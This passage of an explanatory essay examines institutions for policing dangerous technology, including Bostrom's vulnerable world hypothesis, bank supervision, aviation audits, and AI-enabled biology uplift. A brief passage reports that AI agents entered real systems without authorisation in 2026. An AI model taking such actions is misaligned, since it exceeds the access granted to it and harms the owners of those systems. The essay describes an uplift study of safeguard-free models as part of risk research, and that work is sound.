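# Peacekeeping institutions for dangerous new technology and their application to artificial intelligence

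## What would a peacekeeping institution for dangerous technology have to do?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then violated it on a large scale. This breach put everyone at risk, because a contagious agent that leaks from a weapons laboratory, or is released on purpose, spreads just as easily in countries that kept the treaty. The other members had no treaty inspectors to send. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the convention, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, has no monitoring component.

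Criminal law mostly works after the fact, when police find offenders and courts punish them, which deters others. This is workable as long as society survives each crime and most would-be offenders mind getting caught. Neither condition is safe to assume with an engineered epidemic, which leaves preventive policing, or stopping the act before it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the conjecture that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. A peacekeeping institution for dangerous technology would be a body or arrangement that sets limits on dangerous acts, detects breaches, and can stop or punish them.

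### Collective security and its neighbours

In a collective security arrangement, all members promise to act together against any member that breaks the peace. The League of Nations and the United Nations Charter both drew on this idea. It differs from an alliance, in which states A, B and C might promise to defend one another against outsiders D and E. Under collective security, all five would be members, and if B attacked, the other four would have to act against it, including any that were friendly with B and traded with it.

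In arms control, rivals agree to limit the making, holding or use of weapons, but none of them has to fight on another's behalf. A peacekeeping institution for technology would need to combine a limit on what anyone may build with a promise that others will act when somebody violates it.

"Peacekeeping" usually refers instead to the missions that the United Nations sends to countries coming out of a war. UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping* gives three rules for these missions, and the United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a training lesson, still teaches them. The main parties to the conflict must consent to the mission. The mission must be impartial, like a good referee, who still penalises fouls. And it must not use force except in self-defence or in defence of its mandate. Some missions have "robust" mandates, which let them use force to protect civilians from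 imminent attack, but even these need the consent of the host country or the main parties. Peace enforcement under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, by contrast, needs no such consent and can involve military force on a scale that the Charter forbids to states without Security Council authorisation.

Impartiality and minimum force would suit a body that polices technology quite well. Relying on consent would be harder, because a government that had joined a treaty and accepted inspections in advance could still withdraw its consent once there was something for inspectors to find.

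### Five tasks

Any such institution, whatever the technology, has five things to do.

1. Draw a line. The institution states in advance which acts it forbids, precisely enough that a laboratory or a government can tell which side it is on. Dual-use technology, which serves both peaceful and destructive ends, makes this awkward, because the line has to run through the middle of useful work.
2. Detect a breach. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and this is the gathering: inspections, sensors, audits, informers.
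3. Decide that it is one. The evidence is usually partial and the accused usually has an innocent explanation. Some person or council needs the authority to rule on it anyway.
4. Respond in time. Enforcement is what others do to stop, reverse or punish a breach once they have found it. They may be racing a breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability before anyone can respond.
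5. Restrain the enforcer. A body strong enough to stop anybody can also stop rivals, critics and the innocent, so something has to limit whom it may search, on what evidence, and who can overrule it.

Governments can get stuck on the first task. Trager describes a meeting in Geneva in December 2021 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator. After eight years of talks the participants barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks in the following year. On the other hand, a line does some work even when a member crosses it. Trager observes that only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them; he thinks the treaty has probably reduced the effect of these weapons on world affairs a great deal, while granting that nobody can be sure what states would have built without it. (A ban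 that merely drove programmes into hiding would produce the same silence, so this is weaker evidence than it first looks.)

Attempts to define which AI systems to restrict usually refer to compute or frontier models, neither of which measures danger directly. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time. A limit set in FLOP stays fixed even as better methods get more out of the same compute, while a limit on frontier models stops covering a model once enough stronger ones appear.

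Detection, decision and response also share one clock. If a violator needs a time $t_{\text{breakout}}$ to get from its first forbidden step to the finished capability, prevention requires

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}.$$

Excellent sensors don't help if a council uses the whole margin to deliberate. Safeguards against a reckless enforcer, such as a high standard of proof or a right of appeal, mostly add to $t_{\text{decide}}$, so the fifth task conflicts with the third and fourth.

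### A bank that its supervisors were watching

Bank supervision is an ordinary, well-funded version of the same job, with legal powers that no international inspector has. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many technology clients, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was its primary federal supervisor, and two reviews have since examined what the supervisors did.

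The threshold for stricter supervision was poorly set. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021 without coming under the stricter standards for larger banks, and when it did, the rules allowed a long transition, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the first review. Examiners caught some of the bank's problems but missed others. They badly misjudged its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand), rating it as strong from 2017 through 2021. But in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations they identified deficiencies in how it managed interest-rate risk, which helped sink it. In April 2022 the bank's own improved liquidity framework projected a $35 billion funding gap under 30 days of stress, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. When the bank failed, it had 31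 unaddressed supervisory warnings, triple the average for its peers (Federal Reserve, 2023).

The supervisors were too slow to decide. They issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finalised the downgrade. The Federal Reserve called their approach "too deliberative", with staff continuing to gather evidence in search of consensus. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the second review, by an outside firm called Starling. The review found that staff already knew or should have known of the serious vulnerabilities by March 2022, that some of them thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

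The supervisors therefore had about a year to act, but the run took only two days. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, the bank's management expected another $100 billion to go the next day, and the Californian regulator closed the bank. One would fear roughly the same pattern in a breakout, with a long period in which the evidence builds up slowly and then a very short one in which it is too late to act. The comparison makes the general problem look easier than it is, because a regulator can close a failed bank but has no equivalent way to stop an epidemic.

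According to the first review, restraints on the enforcer contributed to the delay. In the years before the failure, supervisory policy had required more proof from supervisors and given more weight to due process for banks. The review found that in some cases this made supervisors slower to act and reluctant to escalate. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the second review found that neither the regulatory changes of 2018 nor any directive from Randal Quarles, who had earlier held her post, caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the new review appeared to "rewrite history". She had already asked for an investigation into the hiring of Starling, citing the firm's connections to Quarles.

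It is hard to tell from outside whether due process was what slowed the supervisors. The Federal Reserve had not released the full second report when NBC Palm Springs reported the findings. The first review was internal, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes it as expedited and limited in scope. The two reviews disagree about whom to blame, but both found that supervisors saw trouble and hesitated, and that finding seems solid.

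### Two levels of policing

The bank's supervisors had the backing of a state, which can police people and firms on its own territory with licences, courts and, in the end, force. An international body has to police states, which have armies and control the territory its inspectors need to enter. People and firms hold most dangerous technology, so controlling it usually requires both levels of policing. Governments police their laboratories and companies, and an international body checks that the governments are doing it.

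Civil aviation already works like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, helps its 193 member states develop common technical standards. ICAO describes applying those standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its auditors examine the laws, resources and other capacities with which each government oversees its own industry, not the airlines or airports themselves. As of January 2025, ICAO had carried out safety audit activities in 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

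ICAO's power to respond is much smaller. After a bad safety audit, it publishes the result and flags any significant safety concern that the state does not address quickly. Otherwise, the audit is meant to find out where the state needs help. ICAO keeps security audits confidential because published gaps could help an attacker. Inspectors of weapons-relevant technology would likewise not always be able to show the public their evidence. The sanctions ICAO lists are part of its procedure for settling disputes between members, and the member states enforce them. They can suspend a defaulting state's vote, and each state undertakes to keep an airline out of its airspace if the airline does not conform to a final decision.

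This arrangement helps a government that wants to oversee its airlines properly but lacks the staff. It is much less useful when the government itself is suspected of wrongdoing. After the apparent forced landing of a passenger plane in Minsk, Belarus, ICAO convened an urgent diplomatic meeting, according to UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (reprinted by Global Issues, 2021). The article adds that ICAO is not a global regulator and cannot arbitrarily close a country's airspace or shut down routes.

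### Who breaks the rule

A state can easily overpower an individual or small group with a laboratory in a garage. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding them and deterring them, since threats do not work on someone who expects to die or stay anonymous. How much an individual can do depends on what the technology requires. Trager thinks it may be impossible to stop the spread of simple, small-scale AI in drones, whereas building the hardware for large coordinated swarms may take the resources of a larger actor. Software is harder to contain than hardware because it can be copied.

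Companies are much easier to find. They have premises, bank accounts, licences they could lose and employees who may talk. They also seldom set out to cause a catastrophe, and are more likely to break the rules by cutting corners under competition. Trager argues that there is often a trade-off between safety and performance, and firms racing each other to market have a reason to sacrifice safety. Fines and liability can change that incentive if the firm's own government wants them to, but a government that sees the firm as a national asset may not want that.

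When a state is the violator, the lower level of policing fails because the state controls the police. The state can also refuse entry, hide the work inside a military programme and threaten whoever tries to stop it. Trager says that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and he expects some states to reject monitoring invasive enough to guarantee compliance. However, states can lose trade, territory and standing with other governments, so deterrence can work on them even though it cannot work on a suicidal individual.

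An autonomous AI system, meaning one that chooses and carries out its own steps without a person approving each of them, is hard to fit into this scheme. Nobody can imprison or fine it, and its operators may not have intended a breach or know that one is under way. Trager points out that autonomous weapons would have to be unpredictable to frustrate an adversary, and that this could make them unpredictable to their own designers. He also worries about attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack, because victims who cannot tell who sent a weapon may strike at whoever they suspect. The institution's third task would therefore include determining both whether there was a breach and who was responsible, which could be the developer, the user or anyone who copied the software. Punishing the responsible party might make the next operator more careful, but it would not stop a system that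 is still running or copies of it on other people's machines.

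## Why can a few actors endanger everyone?

The need for preventive policing of a technology depends on how many actors could use it to do catastrophic harm and how likely each is to try. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument that ordinary government might one day be unable to prevent such harm.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard and expensive to make, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had a nuclear bomb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

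Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he got President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, the banned physicists would speculate about the reason, some would guess right, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. Confiscating the ingredients would work no better, because people would hide batteries and glass. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, the survivors live without electricity or glass, amid police raids and paid informers. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

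Nobody knew in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both phrases.

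Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing and global governance, and a catastrophe well short of extinction is enough to do so.

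The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, which he says has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, states have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary as widely as they do now. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

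With these definitions the argument is short:

1. People will go on inventing things, and they cannot un-invent them.
2. The urn contains at least one black ball.
3. When somebody draws it, the world will still be in the semi-anarchic default condition.
4. So devastation is extremely likely, unless the world changes that condition first.

The argument depends almost entirely on whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom doesn't claim to prove that it does. He calls it an open question but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The easy nukes story shows that a black ball is conceivable and that luck played a part in avoiding one, but it gives no estimate of how likely a future one is.

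The hypothesis alone doesn't establish the need for stronger policing, because there are other possible responses. People could stop developing technology, but Bostrom thinks a complete stop would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work. They could also try to shrink the apocalyptic residual, but he estimates that halving it would cut the risk from small groups by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be. It might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers is equivalent to a shift of only about a third of one power of ten. The remaining options are much stronger preventive policing within states (in the extreme case, constant surveillance of everybody, which has its own dangers) and much stronger governance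 above the level of states.

### Which dangers come from small groups and which from states

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | His example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Safe first strike | States and other powerful actors, pushed by incentives | Global governance |
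| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many ordinary actors, each doing slight harm | Regulation that every state adopts |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter) | Responsible people who misjudge a hidden risk | More caution by whoever goes first, and by those who follow |

The harder a weapon is for a small group to make, the more destructive it must be to count as a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom is not sure this would qualify. If the same group could in a year make a pathogen that would kill billions when released at a single point, it clearly would. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

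States can endanger everyone even when no fanatics are involved, because their incentives can push them toward war. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, which greatly reduced the temptation to strike first. Bostrom imagines a technology that made missile submarines easy to track, so that whoever struck first could destroy the other side and suffer relatively little damage. Fear of being attacked first could then be enough to start a war. Even without such a technology, the Cold War may have come close to nuclear war, though scholars disagree. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, whereas Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, prominent scholars of international security, hold that the probability of nuclear war was very low throughout the Cold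 War.

Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent AI among the dangers from powerful actors. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. Better domestic policing would not reduce this danger. He suspects it might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

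### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that $N$ actors could each cause a catastrophe alone, and that each does so in a given year with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that one of them refrains is $1-p$, and the chance that all of them refrain is $(1-p)^N$. So

$$P(\text{at least one act}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a million such actors each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one acts that year is about 63%. There is one act a year on average, with none in some years and several in others.

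If the police stop a fraction $s$ of attempts, the probability per actor falls to $(1-s)p$, and over $T$ years

$$P_T = 1-\bigl(1-(1-s)p\bigr)^{NT} \approx 1-e^{-(1-s)NpT}.$$

| Attempts stopped | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Practically certain |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Stopping 99% of attempts would be a remarkable achievement for any police force, but in this example it still leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years. To keep that chance under 1%, the police would have to stop about 99.98% of attempts. This is the best argument for seriously considering unusual kinds of prevention.

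The inputs are much less certain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But someone can belong to this group without making an attempt in a given year, and most of those 8,000 would not be among the million people with the necessary skill. The example also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated. If people who have spent years in biology laboratories are ten times less likely than average to want mass death, $p$ drops to one in ten million and the yearly chance without any policing drops from 63% to about 10%. That is still far too high, but dealing with it would take a less extraordinary police force.

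The same formula shows why a handful of states can be as dangerous as a crowd of individuals. Nine states that each had a 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophic war would together produce a yearly chance of almost 9%. (States watch and react to one another, so treating them as independent is especially crude.)

### What if the actors are not independent?

Attempts may not be independent, because one could inspire copycats. Bostrom himself expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would occur to many more people. Suppose attempts come in bursts of ten, with one burst per decade on average. That still averages one attempt per year, but the chance of at least one attempt in a particular year falls from 63% to about 10%. However, if a single success is enough for a catastrophe and the police stop 99% of attempts, clustering hardly changes the risk. The chance of a catastrophe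 stays at about 1% a year, because each burst gives the police ten chances to miss an attempt.

Whether attacks cluster matters enormously when devastation takes several successes. Suppose that nobody stops any attacks, and that society can absorb nine in a year but not ten. If attacks are independent and average one a year, the chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million. If they come in bursts of ten at the same average rate, the chance is about one in ten. Bostrom thinks devastation in the "easy nukes" scenario would require hundreds of people to each destroy a city, without coordinating. The risk would then depend almost entirely on whether the first attack inspires others.

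Policing failures can also happen at the same time. A trick that gets past one scanner gets past every scanner of the same model, and anyone can read about it online. A force that stops 99% of attempts on average may stop nearly all of them for years, then almost none for a month.

The probability $p$ is a guess, and any error in it affects every actor and every year. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a hundred million. Without policing, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years is practically 100% in the bad case and 39% in the good case, or about 70% overall. A single decade without an attempt would nearly settle which case is true, because the chance of such a decade is about one in 22,000 in the bad case and 90% in the good one. But this only works if a million people had the means during that decade, so a past without attempts is little evidence about a weapon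 that doesn't exist yet.

### Actors who mean well

People can also cause harm while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several agents want only the common good, and each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic agent decides for everybody.

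Let the true value be $V^*$, and let each agent see $V^*$ plus an independent error with cumulative distribution function $F$. If the step is in fact harmful ($V^*<0$), the chance that at least one of $N$ agents takes it is

$$P = 1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

If an action's true value is −1 and each agent estimates it with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about half with four agents and 97% with twenty. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

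One real case dates from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy did more harm than the information would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, made a mistake in 1859 when he imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting, as many others could have done.

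The proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is that an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone. In one version of the model, where the true value is also normally distributed with variance 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. Agents could also pool their information or defer to others. All of these approaches require people to recognise the situation they are in. Calculating the threshold also requires a rough idea of how many others are in the same situation, which a laboratory with a secret result may not have.

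Well-meaning actors are far easier to govern than malicious ones, though. They will mostly obey a rule that sends the decision to a review board, so the institution can rely on licences and needs little surveillance. The board must not give every member a veto, or the unilateralist's curse will operate in reverse and the most pessimistic member will decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, though they grant that some vetoes simply reflect national interests.

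### The state's promise of protection

According to Thomas Hobbes, people give up some of their liberty to a state because it can protect them. *The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) argues that technology is undermining that bargain. Networked computers, biotechnology and robotics let individuals attack from far away, and borders no longer mark the limits of what a state must defend. If the state cannot protect its citizens, they have less reason to give up liberty to it.

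The book uses both invented and real stories. In an invented one, a molecular biology student makes smallpox in a university laboratory. American University's *Book Review* recounts a real one, in which OxOmar, a hacker who claimed to be Saudi, carried out cyberattacks against thousands of Israelis. It is not clear whether a state should treat him as a war criminal, a terrorist or an ordinary criminal, and each answer involves different authorities and powers.

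Wittes and Blum still expect the state to provide most of the protection. They want more surveillance with checks on it, and laws that make manufacturers build in safety features and accept liability for their software. They argue that security measures can support liberty as well as restrict it, since airport screening is intrusive but also makes people free to fly safely. Blum told Harvard Law School that she would accept surveillance within bounds if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers with far less accountability than democratic government has". She also predicted that states would increasingly act across borders on their own, including by targeted killing, and raised the possibility of a multinational police force as a way to avoid this. The American University review fairly criticizes the book for never explaining how international policing could get beyond limited liaison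 bodies such as Interpol. An attacker in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop him is the hard case, because better domestic law in the victim's country does not reach him.

### Is the danger growing?

Wittes and Blum say that technologies of attack are spreading at an accelerating rate, but the economist Robin Hanson doubts it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 Overcoming Bias post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapons' lethality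 and found faster-than-exponential growth up to the hydrogen bomb. But he also found that the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, that the heavier weapons needed large support teams, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the world is already moving towards easy nukes. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one bad discovery at some future date. A graph of past damage would have looked flat the day before someone discovered that glass, metal and a battery were enough to make a nuclear weapon. But a hypothesis that no past record could count against is a weak basis for spending money or giving up privacy now, and the lack of a trend should lower our estimate of the danger somewhat.

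Bostrom argues against waiting for clearer evidence because it may arrive too late to act on. He points out that several decades of obvious nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament, and that a blogger could turn a new laboratory result into a recipe within days. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post offers a reply of sorts, that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely disasters that call for more government are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that more government would cause. Bostrom concedes that he wrote almost nothing about the latter in his paper.

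Bostrom suggests a middle course as a start. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Such measures are worth having even if the hypothesis is false. They also suit the early years of a new technology, when only trained people with special equipment can use it.

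People who want mass death are plainly very rare, or else existing weapons would have killed far more people. Bostrom offers criminal hackers as a partial comparison, since some have shut down vital city services for ransom, but he thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The number of such people is the most important number in the argument, and it remains a matter of judgement.

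Governments may also be able to change the size of the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating it as a fixed group of people. He proposes that totalitarian ideologies and regimes radicalise a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion of Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If Ćirković is right, a police state built to catch people in the residual would also add to their number.

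A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens, but if surveillance stops 99% of attempts while doubling their number, the yearly risk in the example above is 2%, still far lower than with no policing. Raising the share stopped from 99% to 99.5% would gain nothing if it also doubled the attempts. When one act is enough to cause devastation and the police already stop most attempts, halving the number of people who try also halves the risk. Reducing motive therefore looks more useful here than under Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10%, which allows for weapons that take many users to cause devastation.

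Ćirković also wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, to find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good map would help a regulator decide what to restrict, but it would also recreate Szilard's problem, because it would be very useful to the people the regulator is worried about.

### Can defence keep up?

If protection improves as fast as attack, strong policing may be unnecessary. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that for land invasion and software flaws, more investment by both attackers and defenders favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

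Their software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system has $N$ flaws. The attacker looks hard enough to find $A$ of them and the defender hard enough to find $D$, each at random. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}.$$

With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects to have 0.9 zero days. This rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten, because the defender has then found every flaw. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, there may be a bad period followed by a much safer one. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender also benefits if automated tools tend to find the same flaws.

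The good outcome requires that defence beat attack wherever the defender is fully prepared, and that the defender be able to cover every point of attack. Defenders must also find flaws faster than developers introduce them in new code. In the model, a flaw is closed once the defender knows about it, but in practice many computer owners take a long time to install a fix, if they ever do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a case where the defender probably never catches up. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, about one missile in ten gets through. Assuming every missile that gets through hits its target, ten missiles mean about one hit and a thousand mean about a hundred. More spending on both sides therefore leads to more hits, because there is never a point at which interceptors cover the whole sky. Garfinkel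 and Dafoe are unsure about drone swarms, and they leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, although those are the cases closest to Bostrom's small groups.

Defence against pathogens at least has a clear goal, which is to cut transmission enough to make an outbreak shrink. If each infected person passes the disease on to three others, that means cutting transmission by more than two-thirds. Clean indoor air and early detection can help without anyone having to identify who released the pathogen or read private messages. They also have some use against ordinary diseases. Bostrom recommends such work as part of "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for a related policy that he calls defensive acceleration.

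Resilience can raise the number of attacks that must succeed to cause devastation, but unlike policing, it does not lower the number of attempts. As the example with ten attacks showed, resilience can help more than very good policing as long as attacks don't come in waves. Bostrom says it is limited when protecting against a technology stays much harder than using it to destroy. No air filter helps against a nuclear explosion, for example. A sensible government would probably pay for defences first and then ask how much policing the remaining danger requires, which could still be a lot for some technologies.

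### What is known about AI so far

By teaching novices what only specialists know, AI could increase the number of people able to do great harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus large language models, the technology behind chatbots (77 people). Between June and August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance, to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers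 (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, and the difference was not significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also made more partial progress, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

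The participants' experiences suggest why the effect was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because many laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

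The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. On the other hand, it may overstate what the participants could do on their own, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

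If AI multiplied the number of capable actors by 1.4, the effect in the many-actors formula would be modest. The yearly chance would rise from 63% to 75% in the unpoliced example, and from 1% to 1.4% if 99% of attempts were stopped. The upper end of the interval would raise that last figure to 2.6%. The larger danger is a model good enough to give this capability to millions of people who lack it, and a trial of last year's models cannot rule that out. Developers can refuse dangerous requests to the models they host, but not requests to open-weight models, which catch up with the best models after a delay.

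AI can act directly on computer systems, because this requires no skilled manual work. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents entered real systems without authorisation. Counting people with apocalyptic motives misses such incidents, because they can happen without the operators intending any breach.

Copies of an AI model also break the independence assumption more thoroughly than copycats do. Because they share training and flaws, a million copies are more like one actor than a million. If the model never breaks into systems in a certain situation, none of the copies will, and the formula overstates the risk. If it does, every copy in that situation may do so at about the same time, and a police force that expected one attempt a year would face thousands in an afternoon.

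## When does collective security stop an aggressor?

Only other governments can stop a government that attacks a neighbour or builds a forbidden weapon, and collective security is a plan for making them do so together. Stromberg's *Collective Security* traces the idea to 1914 and the name to the 1930s. Governments have tried it mostly against invading armies, and that record is the best evidence of how well a promise to punish violators works.

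### What the theory requires

The political scientist Inis Claude argued that collective security needs states to agree on who the aggressor is, to have far more power together than the aggressor has, and to be willing to use that power even when their own interests are not at stake.

States often find it hard to agree on who the aggressor is. Historians still argue about who started the First World War. The League of Nations and the United Nations both spent years trying to define aggression, and some delegates opposed any definition as "a signpost for the guilty and a trap for the innocent". According to American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security*, a UN committee agreed on a convoluted definition in 1974, after 24 years of effort. Agreement would probably be even harder to reach about technology, because an invasion happens in the open, while a forbidden experiment can look just like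 a permitted one from outside the building.

As for power, Claude wrote that the theory "assumes the lonely aggressor", with perhaps an accomplice or two. John Mearsheimer, a critic of the theory, thinks a collective security system could handle at most two aggressive major powers, and only with difficulty. peixian's notes on one of Claude's chapters, titled *Claude*, list further requirements: several great powers of equal strength, universal membership, large-scale disarmament, and economies that depend on one another. Economic dependence presumably matters because sanctions do little to a country that can feed and supply itself. Nuclear weapons make the power requirement very hard to meet, since no coalition could invade a large nuclear state without suffering more damage than its members would accept.

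Most of the dispute is about whether states are willing to act. Charles and Clifford Kupchan, who are sympathetic to collective security, describe its full form as a binding commitment by all members to respond to any aggression anywhere. An aggressor would then expect to face nearly every other state, rather than only those that think they need to fight, as under the ordinary balance of power. For Europe, however, the Kupchans recommend a concert, in which the great powers agree on rules for coordinating their actions.

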